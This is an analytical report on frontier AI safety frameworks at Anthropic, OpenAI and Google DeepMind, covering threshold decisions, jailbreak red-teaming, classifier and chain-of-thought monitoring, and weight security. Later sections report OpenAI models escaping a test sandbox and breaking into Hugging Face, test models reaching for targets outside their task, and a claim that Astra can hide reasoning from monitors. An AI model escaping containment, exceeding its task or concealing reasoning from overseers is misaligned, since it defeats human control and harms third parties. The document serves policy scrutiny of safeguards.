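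The virology questions with images were no longer informative, since even Sonnet 3.7 had outperformed the experts. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most of the publicly described multiple-choice tests in this field. Scores that high don't establish whether a model is safe or dangerous.

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before.

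Anthropic raised its safeguards because of doubts about biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Almost all the published evidence concerned biology. Anthropic ran no tests of its own on the other three kinds of weapon. It relied on the British and American governments' AI safety institutes for analysis of chemical weapons, and on a US nuclear security agency for nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic does not publish that agency's results.

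### Why Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to need ASL-3. Its uplift of 1.70 was only a little higher than Sonnet 3.7's 1.53 under Deloitte's updated grading. Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4.

However, Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both virology tasks, which put it in a middle zone Anthropic had described as "requiring additional evaluation". Participants in the uplift trial had also used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further tests but did not expect them to change its conclusion.

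Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 even though the model's uplift was low enough to rule the threshold out, and kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 even though its virology scores were too high to do so. Each decision is defensible, because Anthropic weighed all the evidence together and the gap between the two models was consistent across the most relevant tests. But an outsider with only the limits and the scores could not have predicted either decision.

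One internal team at Anthropic wrote the report on the models' capabilities, and another criticised it. Anthropic had tested many versions of each model during training, and to be cautious, the report included the highest scores that any version achieved. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided which safeguards the models required.

### How Anthropic ruled out ASL-4

To rule out ASL-4 for weapons, Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 was well below CBRN-4, the threshold at which a model could substantially help a state programme that has its own experts.

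A specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days discussing weapon design with versions of Opus 4 that had no safeguards. The specialist found some uplift in at least one area, but no more than Sonnet 3.7 had provided. All the models clearly fell short on four of six tasks in computational biology. The results on the other two were harder to interpret, partly because models could sometimes find or remember published answers instead of working them out. On a test of creative biology, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, which Anthropic called weak evidence.

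The company tested the model's AI research ability on scaled-down versions of its own researchers' projects. It had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4 scored 0.355. Four employees also tried the model on their own work for more than two hours, and none thought it could do all of a junior researcher's job.

The evidence on weapons is thinner than the evidence for the lower threshold because it relies heavily on one specialist's opinion, but it is more consistent. Opus 4 was far ahead of Sonnet 3.7 on several of the CBRN-3 tests and about level with it on the CBRN-4 tests.

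In the system card, Anthropic repeatedly used its safeguard labels to describe hazards, a practice its policy had dropped seven months earlier. It referred to "ASL-3 capabilities" and called the ability to replace an entry-level researcher "ASL-4 autonomy". The second label is misleading, because that threshold is named AI R&D-4 in the policy and requires the ASL-3 security standard.

### What the deployment protections covered

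Anthropic designed its protections against people without expertise, who would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. To get them, such an attacker would need a universal jailbreak. The company built several layers of defence around this scenario:

- Refusal training, which ASL-2 already required.
- Real-time classifiers, which Anthropic trained on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless uses.
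- Slower and more accurate classifiers that look for jailbreaks afterwards.
- Rewards of 1,500 to 26,000 dollars for people who report universal jailbreaks, and contractors who search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.
- Rapid repair, in which Anthropic generates many variations of a newly found jailbreak and retrains the classifiers on them. It expected to fix many weaknesses within ten days.

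Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that these layers met the standard. In a public challenge against earlier classifiers, several hundred people got past the defences on one question, but only four did so on all eight, each after dozens of hours. The answers they obtained were usually less complete than those of an unprotected model. In automated tests, the classifiers intended for release stopped nearly all attempts that used known jailbreaks.

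These results may overstate how robust the deployed classifiers are. The public challenge concerned chemical weapons. The deployed classifiers were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might therefore be less robust.

A second trial with human participants tested the safeguards against a jailbreak. Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only the internet, one had a model without safeguards, and one had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even with an extra day.

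Unlike OpenAI's earlier post-mitigation tests, this trial started with a working jailbreak. But with eight people in each group, it could have missed a moderate effect, and Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might degrade the model's answers less.

The classifiers required a moderate amount of extra computing power and blocked some legitimate questions. In one test, retraining them against new jailbreaks made them block more harmless questions about advanced biology.

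At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although Anthropic was considering other CBRN threats. The ASL-3 measures did not address dangers outside CBRN, such as cyberattacks. They were also not meant to stop users from getting single, widely available facts or from using a jailbreak that works for only one question. Anthropic exempted some customers from certain classifier blocks if their legitimate work required it, such as research with both peaceful and harmful uses. It first checked that each customer was a genuine organisation, kept its systems secure and had followed the usage rules. It continued to monitor these customers and could switch the classifiers back on.

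Anthropic read the phrase "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" as requiring significant obstacles in the most likely paths to a weapon. It conceded that the standard could be read more strictly, as covering every path or requiring perfect defences, but rejected these readings as disproportionate. It estimated that an effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is tolerable if an attacker needs help for weeks, but much less so if a few hours are enough. Anthropic believed an attacker would need weeks, but admitted that it was uncertain.

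### Security and the limit on outbound data

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls for the ASL-3 Security Standard. Most followed established practice at other companies. Employees seeking approval to access the model weights must use a physical security key and give a reason. Company devices run only approved software, and some changes to sensitive code need additional reviews.

Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a control it considered more unusual. The larger the model, the longer its weights take to copy under such a limit. If the weights filled one terabyte, for example, and data could leave at only one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy them. Defenders could notice the unusual traffic during that time, even if the thief had already broken into the systems. In May 2025 this control was still preliminary.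 Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until undetected theft became very difficult, and thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on isolated networks.

The company reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just within the range it had forecast for this standard. The share had fallen from about 8% a year earlier, although the number of people in these roles may have grown as the company did.

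### Does precaution put off the answer?

A company that applies safeguards as a precaution has less reason to find out whether its model is dangerous. It gains nothing from further tests that confirm the danger, because the protections are already in place, but it can drop an expensive measure if the tests show that the model is safe. It can also leave the question open indefinitely.

Leaving the question open also gives governments and rivals a weaker warning, because "we cannot rule it out" is easier to ignore than "this model can help a novice build a weapon". Perrigo's Time article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called the launch the policy's "first real test". It reported the view of Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, that Opus 4 had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models in internal tests. That comparison did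 not settle whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic answered that testing takes longer as models approach a threshold, and that using the safeguards early would let it improve them before they were essential. This is a persuasive reason to raise the safeguards first, since the alternatives were to postpone the release or to sell a possibly dangerous model with weaker safeguards. But the worry about delay remains, because Anthropic still found its biology results ambiguous in February 2026.

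Anthropic continued to use the ASL-3 protections with later models, and carried them over into its 2026 policy.

### Could anyone outside check?

Outsiders had to take much of the case for Opus 4 on trust because Anthropic kept its detailed threat models, some test limits and results, and its documentation of safeguards on other companies' platforms confidential. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post published on the day of the launch, pointed out that safety policies like Anthropic's were voluntary in the United States, so no regulator would check the company's decisions.

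Anthropic replied that describing the threats in detail could help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold some details. It also published more than it had to, including several weaknesses in its own evidence. The US and UK government institutes tested Opus 4 before its release and were due to receive a nearly complete version of the capabilities report. Outside auditors had reviewed the early design of the security controls, and the rewards for jailbreaks encouraged independent experts to attack the classifiers.

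These checks covered the model's abilities and individual safeguards, but the published reports contain no outside assessment of whether the safeguards as a whole met the standard. Anthropic explained how it had interpreted the standard, so a critic could argue for a stricter reading. The critic would have needed the confidential threat models, however, to show that a stricter reading would have changed the result.

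## OpenAI models at the High and Critical thresholds

Eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under precautionary safeguards, OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, which browses websites, runs code and carries out long tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry even though it wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

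Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards whenever the company could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. In its framework, OpenAI leaves such cases to "holistic judgment" and promises only to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. OpenAI therefore did more to safeguard ChatGPT agent than its framework clearly required.

### ChatGPT agent: the sum of small improvements

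OpenAI explained that its earlier models were already just below the High threshold. Each new model improved only slightly, but several such improvements could together move a model past it. The results of the main biology tests fit this explanation. These tests compare a version of the agent without refusal training to people or to o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
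|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | Above 20% on every stage | o3 with web access also scored above 20% |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | No better than earlier models | Above the human average of 40%, as was the much older GPT-4o |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Highest of the models tested | Below the median expert's 42% |
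| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on know-how | Above 63%, the 80th percentile of experts with PhDs | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| Ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct | o3 averaged 1.5 |

The human average for virology is doubtful, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same set of questions but gives the median expert's score as 22.1%.

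The agent clearly outperformed o3 only on tasks where finding and combining many sources helped. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which set the ten literature questions, judged that this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with the model without safeguards. They saw substantial uplift, mainly for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but also errors that could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months.

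This evidence puts the model close to the threshold but does not show whether the model has crossed it. OpenAI's reasoning about small steps is sound, because a company that compares each model only with the previous one might never find a difference large enough to act on.

### Testing the biological safeguards

At High, the framework requires security controls and, before release, safeguards against misuse. OpenAI listed these in the system card:

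- training the model to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on research that could also serve an attacker
- two monitors covering all of the agent's traffic: a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model that decides whether the user may see an answer
- automated and human review of accounts, with bans and, in extreme cases, reports to the police
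- a team to repair newly found jailbreaks, and a bug bounty to encourage people to report them
- access limits, monitoring and other controls against theft of the weights

The company was also preparing a less restricted version for vetted users in fields such as biodefence.

Refusal training alone produced a safe response 87.9% of the time on difficult prompts written by experts. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in another deliberately hard set, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless.

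Sixteen red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety sent OpenAI 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded its internal risk limits. OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. The research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the product and found three partial weaknesses, but judged it more resistant than other models it had tested in a similar way. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of testing. OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven, but the institute had not yet tested the updated system.

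OpenAI also ran a trial with people who had scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. They took one quiz on making a dangerous biological agent with only a search engine and similar resources, and another with the protected agent as well. With the protected agent, the average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one topic and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI designed the trial to detect an improvement of 0.6 standard deviations, which it called a large effect. The results are fair evidence against an effect of that size but do not exclude a smaller one.

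OpenAI cited this trial again as evidence that users could not gather dangerous information bit by bit. The trial only weakly supports that claim because each quiz lasted an hour and OpenAI expected a real attacker to need weeks or months.

The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal panel, found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It relied on a confidential Safeguards Report, which the system card summarises. *ChatGPT Agent*, an online commentary published the week after the launch, objected that OpenAI had not said whether its security met the High standard. The commentary added that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

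### GPT-5.3-Codex: High in cybersecurity

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI could again neither confirm nor rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced ways to break into systems, automating a whole attack, and working consistently enough to expand the attack or avoid discovery. It chose one test for each skill. A model had to pass all three tests to count as High, but passing them did not prove that it was High, because the simulated targets lacked the active defences and clutter of real networks.

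GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. It matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, in professional-level hacking contests. On a test of attacking web applications, which OpenAI used to measure consistency, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It improved most clearly in simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8.

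In tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but was slightly worse than the earlier model at finding and exploiting software flaws. It solved none of the challenges in a separate test of planning multi-stage attacks. These results make High look like a cautious classification, although OpenAI regards all such scores as a minimum for what a model can do.

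The cyber safeguards resembled the biological ones but allowed more by default. OpenAI blocked clearly harmful actions, such as stealing passwords, and sent some risky requests to a weaker model. Any logged-in user could use the advanced cyber abilities under monitoring, and only frequent users of the riskier functions had to verify their identity. The company wanted to keep these abilities available to defenders, who use many of the same techniques as attackers.

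Outside and internal tests found more weaknesses than OpenAI had reported for ChatGPT agent at release. Over 3,526 hours, red teams found six universal jailbreaks of the monitor and 132 cases that it wrongly allowed. UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that the red teams' jailbreaks did not need to delay the release because other layers of defence remained, and it planned to fix the jailbreaks afterwards.

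The Safety Advisory Group again found the safeguards sufficient. One of OpenAI's reasons was that new universal jailbreaks would be hard to discover. UK AISI found one in ten hours, which is evidence against this, though its testers are more skilled than most attackers, who would also have to avoid having their accounts suspended. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" is broad enough to cover both launches, even though OpenAI patched the known universal jailbreaks in one case and released the model with some unfixed in the other.

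### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

Within a week of the launch, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the accusation could have legal consequences. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required major AI companies to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties that could reach millions of dollars.

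The dispute depended on an ambiguity in the framework that Stein-Perlman had already noticed. The Midas Project relied on the requirement for misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" at High cyber capability, and saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. However, the same row describes the danger from such a model as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

OpenAI replied that both conditions must hold. It had added a note to the system card in which it called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a later version. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, based on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

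If High cyber capability alone triggered the requirement, OpenAI had not met it. The company had been monitoring employees' use of its coding models for five months, but the system reviewed their activity only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

OpenAI's reading is coherent because the misalignment safeguards address the danger that the phrase "in conjunction with" describes. But the requirement contains no such condition, and OpenAI published its interpretation alongside the model that depended on it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the documents were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

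OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was also weak, and the company conceded that it had no robust test for this ability. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work. CAISI, a US government testing centre, had observed GPT-5.3-Codex making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. This does not prove that the model could carry out a severe attack without direction. But OpenAI applied safeguards because it was uncertain about the model's cyber ability, while treating similar uncertainty about its autonomy as a reason not to apply them.

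California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The Hugging Face breach

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reports that two OpenAI models escaped from a locked-down test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Misalignment safeguards are supposed to prevent this kind of behavior. One model was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. They reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that OpenAI could no longer deny long-range autonomy.

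Several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston saw a possible objection in one definition of Critical, which requires a model to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". It was unclear whether the flaws used in the breach qualified. But a model can also reach Critical by devising and executing a novel attack on a well-defended target when given a general goal.

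OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models met the Critical standard. On 7 August it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but it did not separately mention the unreleased model.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

The same announcement covered another model, Astra, which was not involved in the breach. The night before, OpenAI had concluded from new tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, its first model to receive that designation.

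OpenAI based this finding on more than test scores. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of developing attacks from known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra clearly outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during it. Working with experts, Astra then found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

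These results are stronger evidence than OpenAI had for either High decision, because Astra succeeded against real, hardened software. But the definition refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI described success against only a few, so readers must rely on OpenAI's judgment that the ability extends to others.

### A Critical standard written with the model in hand

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards, but gave little detail about those safeguards beyond naming two dangers, malicious people and a misaligned model. OpenAI expected to update the framework with more detail before any model reached Critical.

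OpenAI instead set out its requirements in the September announcement. The safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from attacking well-protected systems with Astra's help. OpenAI must also be able to quickly detect and contain harmful unauthorised actions by the model, and hold the model to a very high standard of alignment. The requirements on unauthorised actions apply inside the company as well as after release, so OpenAI no longer made internal safeguards conditional on a separate finding of long-range autonomy.

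OpenAI paused some of its work while it built these protections. The largest paused project was a reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

| Time in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| 7 August | Announced a pause of internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements |
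| 28 August | Restarted a large reinforcement learning run after setting new requirements for it |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical; some smaller experimental runs remained on hold |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

The new controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection of the weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. The monitors read the model's chain of thought and can prompt staff to interrupt risky activity, whereas the monitoring in February could not prevent harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) attributes the company's new urgency to the breach, the early evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in its own research.

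OpenAI defined the specific safeguards when it was already nearing the threshold, although in 2025 it had named the two dangers they must address. Some of the delay was excusable, because the breach revealed weaknesses that nobody could have listed sixteen months earlier. But a company that writes the standard when its model is nearly finished has an incentive to choose one that the model can soon meet. The September text also mostly describes what OpenAI did for Astra and gives no measurable minimum for the next Critical model.

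OpenAI never fully carried out the halt it had promised. During the weeks when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it stopped only selected work. It formally classified Astra as Critical four days after restarting the large training run, and by then it considered its new requirements sufficient. This is defensible if the duty to halt begins with a confirmed finding, but that reading also lets the company avoid the duty by specifying its safeguards before it announces the finding.

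### The release decision

OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the ordinary version could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws, but not with creating exploits. These limits were stricter than those for GPT-5.3-Codex, which gave every logged-in user monitored access by default. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nonetheless called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

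Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards might mistakenly stop harmless work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users could review a flagged action, but the task would end for customers who reached the model through their own software.

As evidence that the safeguards worked, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the July test and added tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The contrast is encouraging, but OpenAI built this test around one known incident, so it is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in unfamiliar situations. According to Android Central, Astra can hide its reasoning from internal monitors, which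 would weaken chain-of-thought monitoring if it did so, though the monitors also check actions.

On 1 September, while a new round of red-teaming was still under way, OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". OpenAI had attributed similar findings for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex to the Safety Advisory Group, but the September announcement does not say who made the decision. After the release, OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's system card on 22 September that it had updated some of the alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions.

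## The same model under each framework

This section compares the frameworks using two invented models, A and B, because companies often could not tell whether a real model had crossed a threshold.

Model A can guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a known pathogen, well enough to make a mass-casualty attack much more likely. Its other abilities, including programming and hacking, are typical of models of its time.

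Model B can do all of a junior AI researcher's job and much of an experienced research engineer's, but it cannot run a research programme by itself. It gives people seeking weapons nothing they could not find elsewhere, and it is not unusually good at breaking into computers.

Suppose testers agree on all of this. The table shows what would follow under five policy texts.

| Policy | Model | Hazard finding | Security required | Deployment safeguards required | Left to judgment |
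|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A | ASL-3, through the misuse trigger | Non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights; states only at significant expense | The full ASL-3 list, including expert red-teaming | What counts as a "substantial" increase in risk |
| | B | ASL-3 if it succeeds at half of the replication tasks, otherwise ASL-2 | As for A, if ASL-3 | As for A, if ASL-3 | Which tasks are on the list |
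| Anthropic, October 2024 | A | Above the CBRN threshold | ASL-3 Security Standard | ASL-3 Deployment Standard | Whether the measures meet the standards |
| | B | Above the AI research threshold | At least the ASL-3 Security Standard | ASL-2 Deployment Standard | How much more security to add; what to argue about misaligned goals |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | A | CBRN uplift 1 | SL2 (recommended) | An approved safety case before general availability | The safeguards themselves; whether the safety case is adequate |
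| | B | Machine Learning R&D uplift 1, if AI progress would speed up substantially | SL3 (recommended) | As for A | Whether the speed-up is large enough; what a safeguard would consist of |
| OpenAI, beta, 2023 | A | High in CBRN before mitigation | Security hardened against theft | Whatever brings the score down to Medium | The choice of safeguards |
| | B | High in model autonomy before mitigation | As for A | As for A | How to lower the score of a model whose selling point is autonomy |
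| OpenAI, version 2, 2025 | A | High in biology and chemistry | High security controls | Safeguards against misuse before external release | Whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| | B | High in AI self-improvement | As for A | None listed | Whether a general rule for High models adds anything |

### Model A: similar release rules, different locks

Model A crosses a threshold in all five texts, and all five require stronger safeguards before the public can use it. Anthropic's 2024 revision hardly changes the outcome for Model A, because it needs both kinds of protection under either version.

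The release conditions differ in how much danger may remain. OpenAI's beta framework allowed the release of models at Medium, which in the CBRN category meant models that help existing experts create known threats. A safeguarded Model A could therefore have been released while it still helped trained biologists, as long as it was of little use to novices. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that OpenAI's 2024 models o1-preview and o1-mini reached Medium because they helped experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. The other four texts describe less concretely what a released model may still do.

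The policies differ more on theft. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard covers attempts by organised criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies. Google recommends SL2, which covers opportunistic attempts by professionals. If both companies did only the minimum, a criminal gang would find Model A easier to steal from Google. OpenAI's framework doesn't name any attackers, so it can't be compared with the other two on this basis.

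### Model B: stronger security without a restricted product

Anthropic had no threshold for AI research in 2023, so Model B could only have reached ASL-3 through the self-replication tasks. If it passed them, Anthropic would have had to apply all the ASL-3 safeguards, including weapons red-teaming. If it failed, it would have stayed at ASL-2, with security against opportunists only. Because the safeguards came as a single package, Model B would have had either more protection against weapons misuse than it needed or too little security.

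The 2024 policy fits Model B better. Anthropic would raise security to at least ASL-3 but keep the ASL-2 Deployment Standard, so customers would notice little difference. That standard consists of a usage policy, refusal training, automated detection of misuse, filters on the data customers use for fine-tuning, and rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks. But Anthropic had put off specifying further requirements until a model reached the software engineering checkpoint. Model B is already past that checkpoint, so the policy would not have contained the full requirements for it when Anthropic needed them.

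OpenAI changed its treatment of Model B the most. Under the beta, OpenAI could sell the model only once its autonomy score fell to Medium, the level of a model that completes well-specified coding tasks. The beta illustrates such a drop with a sample scorecard of invented results, in which a model that can complete some freelance jobs online completes none after mitigation. OpenAI would have had to sell a weaker Model B or restrict it to trusted parties. In the changelog of version 2, OpenAI wrote that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". The table in version 2 requires only security controls for a model at High in self-improvement, so OpenAI could sell Model B without weakening it.

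However, another passage in version 2 requires every High model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the associated risk before release. This seems to add little for Model B, because OpenAI treats High self-improvement mainly as a warning to prepare for Critical, and filtering customers' requests would not help OpenAI prepare.

Google is the exception. It recommends more security for Model B than for Model A, but it also requires an approved safety case for both, because version 2.0 of its framework treats dangerous AI research as a form of misuse. Google might conclude in the safety case that light safeguards are enough, but the case would still be difficult to write, since many customers would buy the model to improve AI systems. Google DeepMind conceded that models at these levels may require measures beyond security and deployment safeguards, so that social institutions can keep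 up with faster progress.

Guarding Model B's weights closely makes sense even if anyone can rent the model, because theft gives more access than rental. A thief with enough chips can run any number of copies, retrain them and never lose access, while a customer buys a limited amount of use from a company that can monitor and close the account. This difference is a good reason to treat a small business differently from a thief, but a weaker one for a rival laboratory that could afford thousands of copies at once. Neither Anthropic's 2024 policy nor version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires a limit on how much of Model B one customer may buy.

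The company that built Model B would probably be its heaviest user, but the newer texts have a gap in their coverage of internal use. Under the beta, "deployment" meant release outside the company, and OpenAI could continue developing a model at High. It could therefore have used the full Model B in its own research while withholding it from the public. Version 2 lists no safeguards for internal use at this threshold, and Google's approval rule covered only general availability. Anthropic's 2024 Deployment Standard does cover employees, but only at the ASL-2 level. Of the five texts, only Anthropic's 2023 policy would have imposed stricter controls on internal use, and only because it bundled them with its other safeguards. When the companies matched safeguards to each threshold separately, they lost a protection that Model B would have needed.

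Under the versions current in late 2026, all three companies would still count Model A as dangerous, but they might not count Model B. Since February 2026, Anthropic has set its research threshold at replacing or dramatically accelerating whole teams, which Model B cannot do alone. Model B would fall under the row on sabotage if Anthropic relied on it heavily enough. In version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the lower research threshold applies only once someone has used the model to speed up AI progress substantially.

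### How much a finding settles

If a company announced only that Model A had crossed its threshold, how much could a reader work out about the protections?

A reader of the October 2024 policy would know the names of two standards, the criteria for meeting them and the list of attackers to stop. A reader of Google's version 2.0 would know a recommended security level and that the company must write a safety case, but nothing certain about what the safety case would contain. A reader of OpenAI's version 2 would know a list of security practices and the three claims the company can make about malicious users.

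If red teams found a universal jailbreak just before the release, Anthropic would have to show that it can find and fix such breaches quickly enough that attackers gain no meaningful help. Google's governance body would have to decide whether the safety case still held. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could accept that the refusals had failed and rely on monitoring. Each company could end up either releasing the model or refusing to. Anthropic's criteria leave the least room for argument, although its own executives decide whether the company has met them.

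The companies also differ in how easily they can depart from the expected safeguards:

- Anthropic's executives could approve equivalent interim measures, but a change to the standard itself needed the board's approval.
- Google could adjust a recommended security level as its understanding of the risk changed, and version 2.0 describes no separate procedure for doing so.
- OpenAI calls the entries in its table "guidelines", although most of them begin with the word "require". Changes to the framework go through the advisory group to the company's leadership, which makes the decision, and the board can reverse it.

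Of these texts, Anthropic's therefore tied safeguards most firmly to capability thresholds. OpenAI's ties them more firmly for security than for misuse. Google's committed the company more firmly to a release procedure than to the protections themselves.

### When a rival does without the safeguards

All three companies have considered what they would do if other developers were less careful. Suppose a rival releases a model that helps novices as much as Model A does, and its only safeguard is refusal training that users can easily get around.

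In 2023 this would have changed nothing at Anthropic, which excluded other companies' models from its baseline.

Footnote 18 of the October 2024 policy, kept in version 2.1, softened this position by letting Anthropic lower its Required Safeguards if a careless rival seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. The footnote required Anthropic to acknowledge the danger and press for regulation, but it set no minimum level of protection, so Anthropic could have given Model A weaker protections than the rival's and still complied.

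OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025 with stricter conditions. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then relax its own requirements in that area if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It must also share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

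The last condition matters because companies may react to each other. If every developer had Anthropic's footnote, each could cut its protections in response to another's cuts, and the wording would set no limit on how far they could go. If every developer had OpenAI's clause instead, the least careful company could never invoke it, because no other company would have weaker safeguards. The others could still reduce their safeguards to just above that company's level, which might be very low. Neither clause requires a company to restore its safeguards once the rival improves.

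Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has no comparable clause and hardly needs one, because it only recommends security levels. Google wrote that these recommendations would be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field adopted them, and that the field as a whole must take on SL4. The accompanying announcement called this a collective-action problem. In version 3.0, Google called frontier safety and security "a global public good". These remarks explain why Google might hold back, but they don't specify what a rival would have to do first or what Google would owe the public in return.

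The reasoning is strongest for theft, because a state that wants an automated researcher needs only one copy. Strong security on Model B achieves little if an equally capable model is poorly secured elsewhere. The reasoning is fairly strong for help with weapons, provided the rival's model is as useful and as easy to obtain. Even then, Model B would give attackers a second source if the rival later fixed its safeguards or closed their accounts.

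The reasoning mostly fails for misalignment. If Model B might sabotage the company that uses it, monitoring it prevents that harm whether or not other companies monitor their own models. Google is right that controlling this risk requires the field to protect every system with critical capabilities, but monitoring any one system still removes the danger that system poses. The Anthropic and OpenAI clauses do not distinguish between these cases.

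By 2026 the collective-action argument had moved from a footnote to the centre of Anthropic's policy.

### Changing the safeguard while the threshold stands

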